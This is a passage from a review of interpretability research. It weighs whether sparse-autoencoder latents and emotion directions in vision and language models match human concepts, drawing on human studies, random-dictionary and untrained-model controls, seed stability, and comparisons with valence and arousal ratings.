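People can often answer without understanding the neuron. If the weak examples all show corn, people can reject the new picture of corn. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the strong examples with images that gave almost no information about the neuron. People should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for one model and 53.6 per cent for another. Earlier research had ranked the first model as more interpretable, by 83 per cent to 80, but the second ranks higher when scores are measured from these baselines.

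In their own test, people see nine photographs that strongly activate an SAE latent, heatmaps of where it responds in each, and an artificial image made to activate it as much as possible. They then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect it to respond. Let *p* be the share of the new photograph's heatmap with values no higher than the value at the click, and *p*_μ the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

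*s* = 0.5 *p* / *p*_μ if *p* < *p*_μ

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ) otherwise

If the average value is at the 60th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.875. In another task, participants described the latent in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of different people's descriptions.

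Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, trained on photographs that people have labelled. The other four are foundation models, trained for a wide range of uses. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images paired with text. The last column gives the share of human choices on THINGS triplets that each model predicts, taken from Colin, Oliver and Serre's *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

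| Model | Locating score (%) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence | THINGS triplets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 40.8 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. DINOv2 classifies photographs more accurately than ViT-B (84% versus 79%), yet its latents were the hardest to locate. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's latents, although they agreed with each other least. A researcher's confidence that they understand a latent is therefore poor evidence that the label is right.

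The gap may not hold for supervised models in general, since only two were tested and the smaller one barely beat DINOv3 and CLIP at locating. The choice of latents may also have favored the supervised models. Colin and colleagues tested the latents that mattered most for sorting photographs into named classes, which is the kind of task supervised models train on.

Models whose latents responded to smaller areas had higher locating scores, and this was the best predictor of the score, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six models. The scoring formula doesn't produce this advantage, because random clicks can score lower on a concentrated heatmap. If the heatmap's average value is at the 80th percentile, for example, random clicks would average 0.35 instead of 0.5. People probably find these latents easier because the heatmaps highlight something definite, such as a wheel, whereas they have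 to guess when a latent responds to half the picture.

### Whether training on human similarity helps

If a model's similarities are closer to people's, its latents might be easier for people to recognise. Across the six models, the share of THINGS choices a model predicts correlates at 0.84 with its locating score. But six models are too few to conclude much, and the rank correlation of 0.77 is not statistically significant. A model's agreement with people about fine visual differences, such as those between two slightly different versions of a picture, did not predict its locating score at all.

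An experiment that changes a model's training gives stronger evidence. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre compared DINOv2 with a version trained further on people's similarity judgments. In clicking tests with 119 people, the median score was 71.2 per cent for the original, 86.8 per cent for the retrained version and 78.1 per cent for DINOv3. The extra training also lowered DINOv2's accuracy in classifying photographs by seven percentage points.

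The extra training used judgments about fine visual differences, which had predicted nothing across the six models. A likely explanation is that the training made the latents respond to smaller areas, a change Colin and colleagues saw when they inspected them. This would make clicking easier whether or not the latents had become more like human concepts. Asking people to describe the latents of both versions would help show whether they had.

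### Whether people see the same latent in two models

People can also judge whether latents from different models respond to the same thing. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the SAEs of two models can agree. In translation, encoding an image with one model's SAE and decoding the result with the other's gives the other model's activation. In concept consistency, latents with the same number in the two SAEs are active for the same images. Training SAEs for one kind of agreement did not reliably produce the other, just as two systems can have the same distances without sharing axes.

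Dhimoila and colleagues score consistency by training a probe to recognise a category of image from a few latents in one model, then applying the same weights to the same-numbered latents in the other. They compared this score with the judgments of eight volunteers, who completed 2,063 trials. Each trial showed the images that most activated a latent in one model, plus two sets of images from the other model, one for the latent with the same number and one for a random latent. The volunteer picked the set that looked more like the first model's images.

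Volunteers picked the matching latent in 66.5 per cent of trials when the probe had transferred well and 58.6 per cent when it had transferred badly. For SAEs trained separately, where the numbering of latents is arbitrary, they were right 51.7 per cent of the time, close to guessing. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times higher after good transfer than after bad (95 per cent interval 1.24 to 1.81). The score therefore tracks something people can see, although they still chose wrongly about a third of the time in the best condition. Volunteers only compared pictures, so two latents could look alike to them without either matching a concept they had.

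### Whether latents form hierarchies like people's

People know that a robin is a bird and that a bird is an animal. Fedzechkina and colleagues found signs of a similar hierarchy in the neurons that language models share between concepts. In a hierarchy of latents, the "bird" latent would be active whenever the "robin" latent is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues looked for such relations in six types of SAE trained on image activations (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, 2026). For most types, they treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active in at least about 90 per cent of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active. They then checked whether the child responded to a narrower range of images than the parent, and whether their activations rose and fell together.

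In an ordinary TopK SAE trained on CLIP, about a third of the 6,144 latents belonged to a hierarchy, nearly always with two levels. One type of Matryoshka SAE produced hierarchies with five or six levels. Another type of SAE has a hierarchy built into its design, but its child latents often had no coherent meaning.

The main obstacle was that specific latents absorbed general ones. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which both latents stay active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. Every type of SAE they tested had many groups of latents like this. This weakening is a particular problem for the axis claim. Suppose an SAE has a "robin" latent that weakens "bird" on photographs of robins, but no latent for the cassowary. The "bird" latent could then be more active for the cassowary than for the robin, although people consider the robin a better example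 of a bird.

Grandien and colleagues tested their measures on the human-made ImageNet hierarchy. By one measure, the child was narrower than its parent in 94 per cent of pairs, so that measure works on at least one human hierarchy. But a set of latents can also score well when no person would call the child a kind of the parent. One SAE put angels under "birds", probably because of their wings, and eggs under "chickens". In another group, swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables came under "pool", which reflects an English word that CLIP learned from captions. The hierarchies in *CFM* (2026) also mix relations, linking objects to their parts and materials, and electricity to solar panels and charging.

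People make these associations too, but they reason differently about kinds. Someone who learns that all chickens carry a certain gene for feather colour will expect hens, but not eggs, to have feathers of that colour. Co-activation alone can't distinguish a kind of chicken from something associated with chickens.

### Why a recognisable pattern may not be a human concept

People can learn to recognise a pattern they had no concept of before, as Bourne's participants did with an "either but not both" rule. Similarly, nine photographs and heatmaps might teach people to click wherever a dark roof edge meets a bright sky. Their high scores would show that they can predict where the latent activates, but not that they normally divide up scenes that way.

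A latent may be easy to recognise even if another training run of the same method would not have found it. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start. Only about half of the latents for CLIP and DINOv3 had a counterpart in the second SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5, but leaving out the latents without counterparts changed no model's locating score by more than 3.3 percentage points.

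When several people independently describe a latent in similar words, they are more likely to have had the concept already. But their description may be too broad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show birds, 70 of them songbirds, and a latent is active for exactly those 70. The nine photographs that activate it most would all show birds, and most people would probably call it "bird". Its F1 with the label "bird" would be 0.82. Editing a songbird out of a photograph would turn the latent off, and people could easily click on the right place in another photograph of a songbird. The latent would do well on all these tests even though it doesn't respond to other birds, such as penguins and ostriches.

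To catch this, researchers need to test weak activations and unusual category members as well as the strongest examples. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that comes closer to testing the axis claim. Twenty people saw images from different points along a dimension fitted to human similarity judgments, then placed new images on it. Similarities computed from their placements correlated strongly with similarities computed from the dimension.

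Researchers could do the same with a "bird" latent, using only birds as the new images. They could then ask a second group of people, who have never seen the latent, how typical each bird is. If the first group predicts the latent's activations well but the second group's ratings don't follow those activations, people can learn what the latent responds to, but the latent doesn't rank birds the way their own concept does.

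## Controls for structure supplied by the extraction method

A "bird" latent could rank birds as people do for reasons that have little to do with the model. The SAE may have created the ranking by merging two of the model's directions, or the texts or pictures in the test may already contain it. A researcher who searches tens of thousands of latents may also find one that fits the human ratings by luck. Researchers can repeat the test on something that lacks the structure, such as a dictionary of random directions or an untrained model, and see how far the score falls.

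### Recovering known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match the data. They computed the cosine similarity between each true direction and its nearest latent.

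In the easier version, all directions appeared equally often, and TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200. In the more realistic version, some directions were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

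Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones, which explains how an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most directions. At these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of directions account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for about 99 per cent. An SAE might well have no latent for a rare concept such as "cassowary", even if the language model had a direction for it.

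Korznikov and colleagues made their directions appear independently, which real concepts don't. They also tried a benchmark with correlated directions. With 20 latents active, the average cosine between a true direction and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other SAEs. The identifiability theorems that favour SAEs concern the sparsest explanation of the activations, but training doesn't always find it.

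### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, whose true directions are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. Their main tests used Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 numbers in each activation and 73,728 latents in each SAE. They had three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, but it learns when each latent should be active.
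- The frozen encoder learns the directions, but random weights largely determine when each latent is active.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its random directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

To test interpretability, the researchers had one language model describe each latent from texts that activated it, and another use the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. For probing, they picked the latent that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and used it as a classifier. For editing, they replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", hoping the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

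The baselines nearly matched the trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly beat it on editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these figures come from different baselines, and none did well on everything. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
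| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so with one latent the frozen encoder improves on guessing by about 60 per cent as much as the trained SAE does. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs significantly outperformed the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Training usually helps, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own directions.

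Even with the decoder frozen, training changes which texts activate each latent, and the descriptions depend only on those texts, so the interpretability result is less surprising than it looks. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

### How much a nearly random direction can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the least random of the baselines. If *r* is a latent's random starting direction, the SAE can move the latent to

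*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any direction perpendicular to *r*, and all three have length 1. In 2,304 dimensions, a concept's direction will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to *r*. The SAE can therefore point *u* at the concept, which gives *d* a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so *d* can be far from random in the way that matters.

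Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 may be enough to edit the model's output.

They also tightened the limit to cosines of 0.9 and 0.95, which cap the length of the learned part of each direction at 0.44 and 0.31. Editing scores fell only from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68, and probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64 in both cases. But even 0.31 is about 15 times the typical cosine between random directions, and editing fell to 0.55 when the directions were frozen. The editing result is therefore poor evidence that random directions do as well as trained ones. The probing result is stronger evidence, because probing scored 0.69 with the decoder frozen, although training still determined when each direction activated.

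Tests against human labels seem to separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared latents with expert-labelled attributes of clinical trials. Trained latents detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for a random dictionary of the same size and 5 for neurons. But the paper reports only that the trained SAE was at least as accurate as the random dictionary at predicting whether a trial would be completed.

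Klotz and colleagues also found that their scores for matching labels dropped sharply for an untrained SAE. However, CKNNA, a score that compares which items are each other's nearest neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones. This is probably because a large set of random directions roughly preserves the distances between activations. An SAE can therefore do well on a similarity test even if none of its latents are meaningful.

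### Untrained models

Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the dictionary. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described the latents, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted where each latent was active. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random copies. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave a word a new random embedding each time it appeared.

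Labels for latents from the random copies can still be correct, because a random model responds consistently to the word "robin" and an SAE can have a latent for that word. In the random copies, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those of the trained model became less tied to particular tokens at later layers. If all the weights are random, "robin" would be closer to "crow" than to "fork" only by chance, so comparison with human similarity and typicality judgments should distinguish an untrained model from a trained one better than description scores do.

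### Training the same SAE again

If a latent reflects the model rather than an accident of the SAE's training, it should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across seeds.

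Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. When they used a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though descriptions of the latents could still score well. Retraining can therefore reveal a failure that doesn't show up in description scores.

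Stable latents also look more like concepts. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Greater stability comes with less explained variance, at least when researchers train a single SAE. In an older type, which uses ReLU and a penalty on total activity, 81 per cent of latents were stable and only 0.3 per cent were unstable. But it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at a similar sparsity.

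Latents can keep changing after reconstruction stops improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that did arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Longer training doesn't make every latent stable, though. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

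### How size can create a typicality ranking

A latent that appears with every seed may still get its structure from the SAE, because all the runs share the same biases. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes one such bias, in which an SAE too narrow to give each concept its own latent mixes correlated concepts in one latent because this reduces reconstruction error. Widening the SAE reduces this mixing but worsens the absorption of general latents by specific ones.

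Mixing could even produce what looks like a human typicality ranking. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "bird" and "flies", but the SAE has only one latent for both. A robin's activation is (1, 1), a penguin's is (1, 0), and 80 per cent of the birds in the training data fly. The single direction with the smallest squared error is about (0.75, 0.66). The robin scores 1.41 on this direction and the penguin 0.75, which matches people's judgement that robins are more typical birds. But the model represents "bird" equally strongly in both, and the ranking arises only because the SAE has one latent for two directions. Retraining the SAE with a new seed would give the same result, but using a wider SAE might not.

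### The geometry each type of SAE favours

The type of SAE matters too. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each type suits concepts with a particular geometry.

| SAE type | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | Where its score is among the *k* highest | Those that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
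| SpaDE | Near a learned point, relative to other learned points | Those that lie far apart |

A ReLU latent can't isolate a middle band, such as "lukewarm" on a temperature line. Hindupur and colleagues tested this limit with clusters of points in two dimensions. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate.

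In a test on five clusters that had between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A TopK SAE may therefore represent a simple concept well and a complex one badly, even if the model represents both equally clearly.

SpaDE is the researchers' own design. It computes

*f*(*x*) = sparsemax(−λ‖*x* − *w*ᵢ‖²)

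where *w*ᵢ is the learned point for latent *i*, λ sets how quickly activity falls with distance, and sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1, many of them zero. Its best latents had an F1 of 1 for both kinds of cluster.

SpaDE resembles prototype theory because its latents respond to how close an input is to a point, while the weighted sum in a ReLU latent is more like family resemblance. If a researcher used SpaDE and concluded that the model stores prototypes, that conclusion would partly reflect SpaDE's design. Comparing several types of SAE with the same human ratings would show how much of a match depends on the type of SAE.

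### Concepts that lie on curves and surfaces

All these SAEs rebuild activations from straight directions, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents many concepts on curves or surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. Examples include the circle of weekdays and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, organised by hue and lightness. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers moved activations gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

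An SAE can represent a curve with a few latents that together span the flat space containing it, or with many latents that each cover one stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Reconstructing a curve took far more latents than the number of dimensions in its space. When the curve represented calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, peaking every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

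This makes the label of a single latent partly arbitrary. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A latent that points at Wednesday gives Wednesday a score of 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, and the other days scores below zero. If the latent from another training run points halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, it gives those two days 0.90 and Tuesday and Friday 0.22. A reader might label the first latent "Wednesday" and the second "midweek", although the model and its representation of the week are the same.

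Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such choices explain some of the differences between seeds, and Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this. In artificial data with 100 known directions, they put 20 of them in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared with nearly every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different seeds covered much the same part of activation space. These results don't show that every unstable latent has this cause.

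A set of latents can therefore match the human concept of a week even if no single latent does. To test this, researchers could compare distances within the space the latents span with human similarity judgments. They would first have to find the right latents, and the latents' directions are a poor guide. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, latents for the same concept were easier to identify from their joint activity than from the cosines between their directions.

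### Known concepts that occur together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested what happens when concepts are correlated. They generated about 382,000 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often particular values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then looked for the latent or probe that correlated best with each value in 1,007 separate test sentences.

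Probes' scores began to fall once the correlation between concepts passed 0.5, but probes still did better than SAEs until it reached about 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of texts, stayed steady even at a correlation of 1, as their theory predicts. Most SAE latents tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents, and classifiers generally needed about ten latents to reach their best accuracy.

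Even latents that tracked one concept often changed others when used for steering. To measure this, Mueller and colleagues divided the change in the target by the total change in the seven to nine values of the other concepts. For ReLU SAEs on Pythia 70M, this ratio averaged 0.29 when the correlation was only 0.1, so a typical side effect was a little under half the size of the intended change. TopK SAEs did better, at 0.84.

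Steering along two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The side effects therefore didn't come from interactions between latents, and a lack of interaction between two latents isn't evidence that each changes only one concept.

### Controls for a claim of human correspondence

| Control | What to do | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Repeat the test with random and partly frozen dictionaries of the same size and sparsity | Any large dictionary would contain a match |
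| Shuffled labels | Reassign the human labels or ratings at random and repeat the whole search | The search could fit any set of labels |
| Untrained model | Apply the same method to a model with random weights | The match comes from the test items or the network's design |
| Simple word embeddings | Run the test on Word2Vec or the model's input embeddings | The meanings of single words are enough to produce the match |
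| New seeds | Retrain the SAE several times and look for the same latent | The latent is an accident of one training run |
| Held-out items | Choose and label the latent using some items, then test it on others | The latent fits only the items used to choose it |

Shuffled labels and held-out items matter most when researchers search a large dictionary. Suppose someone compares 73,728 latents with typicality ratings of 50 birds. Even if every latent were unrelated to typicality, the best one would usually correlate with the ratings at nearly 0.6, assuming independent latents with bell-shaped activations. Researchers could detect this problem by shuffling the ratings and repeating the search, or by testing the chosen latent on new birds. They should shuffle ratings only within each category, because a latent that only separates birds from tools would correlate much better with the real ratings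 than with ratings shuffled across both categories.

Simple word embeddings can be a demanding baseline. Word2Vec tracked human typicality ratings better than much larger models did, so a latent that only equalled its score would add nothing to what could already be learned from text with this older method. Heap and colleagues also tested models whose weights were randomized except for the trained word embeddings. Researchers could use the same design to test how much of a match depends on the layers above the embeddings.

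What a failure means depends on the control. If a latent does no better than shuffled ratings or fails on new birds, there is no good evidence of a match. If word embeddings do just as well, the match may be real, but the model's later processing may have added nothing to it. If the latent disappears with a new seed, a group of latents may still match the concept. None of the six controls would catch the narrow SAE that merged "bird" with "flies", so researchers should also vary the size and type of SAE.

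*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used SAE latents to detect the effects of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. A random dictionary with the same number of latents and similar sparsity detected the effects about as clearly. The researchers kept the finding that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace, but concluded that it was not evidence about trained SAE latents.

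## Emotion directions compared with human ratings and tested by steering

The most varied evidence about concept directions concerns emotions. Researchers have compared the geometry of emotion directions with human ratings in more than a dozen models, and have steered several of those models along the directions. Most of the ratings use two scales, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is).

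### Building 171 emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", and built a vector for each in four steps.

1. The model wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. It had to convey the emotion without naming it.
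2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the results over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, giving *d*ₑ for emotion *e*.
4. They found the directions *p*ₖ along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues, and removed them from each vector:

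*v*ₑ = *d*ₑ − Σₖ (*d*ₑ·*p*ₖ)*p*ₖ

Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the "afraid" vector can't simply reflect a topic that frightening stories tend to share.

The researchers then computed the principal components of the 171 vectors. The first component explained 26 per cent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15 per cent and ran from serene and reflective emotions to angry and playful ones. For the 45 words that also appear in James Russell and Albert Mehrabian's 1977 human ratings, the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

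Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this result surprising and treated it as a sanity check on their vectors. They wrote that a simple embedding model might show similar structure if applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone.

Coarse structure can also make a correlation of 0.81 easier to reach, as in the example of the birds and tools. If human ratings are spread evenly from −1 to 1, scoring every pleasant emotion 1 and every unpleasant one −1 gives a correlation of 0.87 with those ratings, even though "ecstatic" and "content" get the same score.

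### Why a principal component may be only convenient

Principal component analysis doesn't use the human ratings, so a match between a component and valence is more informative than a match from a direction fitted to those ratings. But the components depend on which words are on the list. Adding 50 more words for kinds of fear would change the directions of greatest variance, even if the model stayed the same.

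For example, Sofroniew and colleagues found arousal in a mix of the second and third components, and the mix varied by layer. If these two components had equal variance, their exact directions would be arbitrary, as with size and tameness. The direction halfway between them could then match arousal perfectly, even though each component correlated with arousal at only 0.71.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found something close to this in Gemma 2 27B, where the second and third components account for 13.4 and 11.6 per cent of the variance. At the main layer, the second component correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.67, and the best mix of the two components reached 0.75. Five layers earlier, the figures were 0.41 and 0.71. Fitting a mix always raises the correlation a little, but that can't easily explain the gap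 at the earlier layer. When Hollowell recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions, the second component's median correlation with arousal fell to 0.43. Gemma seems to have an arousal direction, but it isn't reliably the second component.

Even a perfect match with human similarity judgments wouldn't show which directions should get the emotion labels. Sofroniew and colleagues also built separate vectors for the emotions of the person speaking in a dialogue and those of the other person. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, so the model has at least two "afraid" directions, but the pattern of similarities between emotions was much the same in each set. Since rotating a set of vectors doesn't change the distances between them, both sets could match human similarity judgments equally well.

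### Replications in other models

Hollowell's study is the closest replication. It uses the same emotion words, prompts and number of stories, and Claude again wrote the stories, but the activations come from a base model, which has no training as an assistant. The first component's correlation with valence was 0.72. Because this is based on only 45 words, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.54 to 0.85, and includes Claude's 0.81. The correlation with arousal was 0.67, almost the same as Claude's, but Hollowell doesn't count this result as replicated because it held only for the full set of emotions and in later layers.

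Hollowell also tested whether input embeddings alone might be enough to produce the valence and arousal structure, by averaging Gemma's input embeddings for the tokens in the stories. The first component correlated with valence at 0.48, but the second correlated with arousal at only 0.18. Much of the valence structure therefore comes from which words the stories use, while arousal seems to depend more on the model's later processing.

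van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, had two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then ran both sets through both models. At the best layers, the correlations with valence were 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma. Arousal never exceeded 0.21 with the stories Apertus wrote, but reached 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's. Both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the difference probably lies in the stories. When Gemma read Apertus's stories, the first component's match with valence fell to near zero by layer 18, although the overall geometry changed little. Valence had probably moved to other components rather than disappeared.

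Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, show a similar contrast. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions from stories, photographs of faces and generated pictures. The vectors' agreement with human valence ratings was fairly stable, while their agreement with arousal ratings varied with the source. Both results are weak evidence, because a correlation across only six emotions has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

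The source affected the measured similarities between emotions more than the choice of model did. The tables of similarities had a median correlation of 0.95 when two models received the same source, but 0.66 when one model received two different sources. With one collection of face photographs, the vectors placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. A researcher who used only those photographs might have concluded that the models organise emotions quite differently from people.

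Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. They measured the distance between two emotions by how easily a classifier could tell their activations apart, and placed the emotions on a plane according to these distances. They then rotated and rescaled the plane to fit human ratings. The fit was significantly better than with shuffled labels in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B. Because the method chooses the best rotation, this supports the similarity claim but not the axis claim.

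In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used SAE latents for 26 kinds of emotion in English and Chinese. Their English "emotion space" for Gemma 2 9B included 8,249 latents, about half of the roughly 16,000 in the dictionary. They reduced this space to three dimensions with a method guided by the emotion labels. Each dimension correlated significantly with both valence and arousal, so none isolates either one.

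In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models to rate 27 emotion words, then fitted valence and arousal axes to those ratings rather than to human ones. In Llama, the emotions' positions on the axes correlated with the model's ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, over the same 27 emotions used for fitting. This shows that the model's activations are consistent with its answers, but not that either matches human ratings.

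Sun and colleagues then checked the axes against human ratings of 44,728 words. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, and they suggest that arousal depends on context that single words lack. They also fitted the axes to human ratings of the 27 emotions. The valence axis hardly moved, but the cosine between the two versions of the arousal axis was as low as about 0.65, an angle of about 50 degrees.

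| Study | Emotions | Ratings | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 | Human | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | 171 | Human | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | 171 | Human | 0.72 to 0.83 at the best layers | 0.17 to 0.45 at the best layers |
| Xing and colleagues | 6 | Human | Fairly stable | Varies with the source |
| Choi and Weber | 20 and 16 | Human | Significant joint fit in most layers | Same joint fit |
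| Wu and colleagues | 26 | Human | Significant on all three dimensions | Significant on all three dimensions |
| Sun and colleagues | 27 | The model's own for fitting, human for checking | 0.71 on human ratings | 0.23 on human ratings |

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared models with each other but not with people. The similarities among 21 emotions correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 across five families of small models. But changing details of the method, such as the number of prompts, the token position and the layer, could reduce agreement between two sets of vectors from the same model to 0.02 or 0.03. Low scores for arousal in some of these studies may therefore reflect the method more than the model.

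### How theories of emotion affect the choice of ratings

Valence and arousal are the natural reference for emotion directions if Russell's theory of emotion is right. In that theory, they describe core affect, a continuously changing feeling that becomes a particular emotion when a person attributes it to a cause and labels it. Even under this theory, a position on the two axes is only part of an emotion concept. For example, someone who feels pleasantly excited might call the feeling surprise if the cause is an unexpected gift, but something else if it is a football match.

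The psychologist Paul Ekman instead proposed a small number of basic emotions, including the six that Xing and colleagues used. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a model that confused them could still match the pleasantness and arousal scales perfectly. Russell and Mehrabian had a third scale, dominance, which measures how much in control a person feels. Dominance could help separate fear from anger, but neither Sofroniew and colleagues nor Hollowell compared their components with it.

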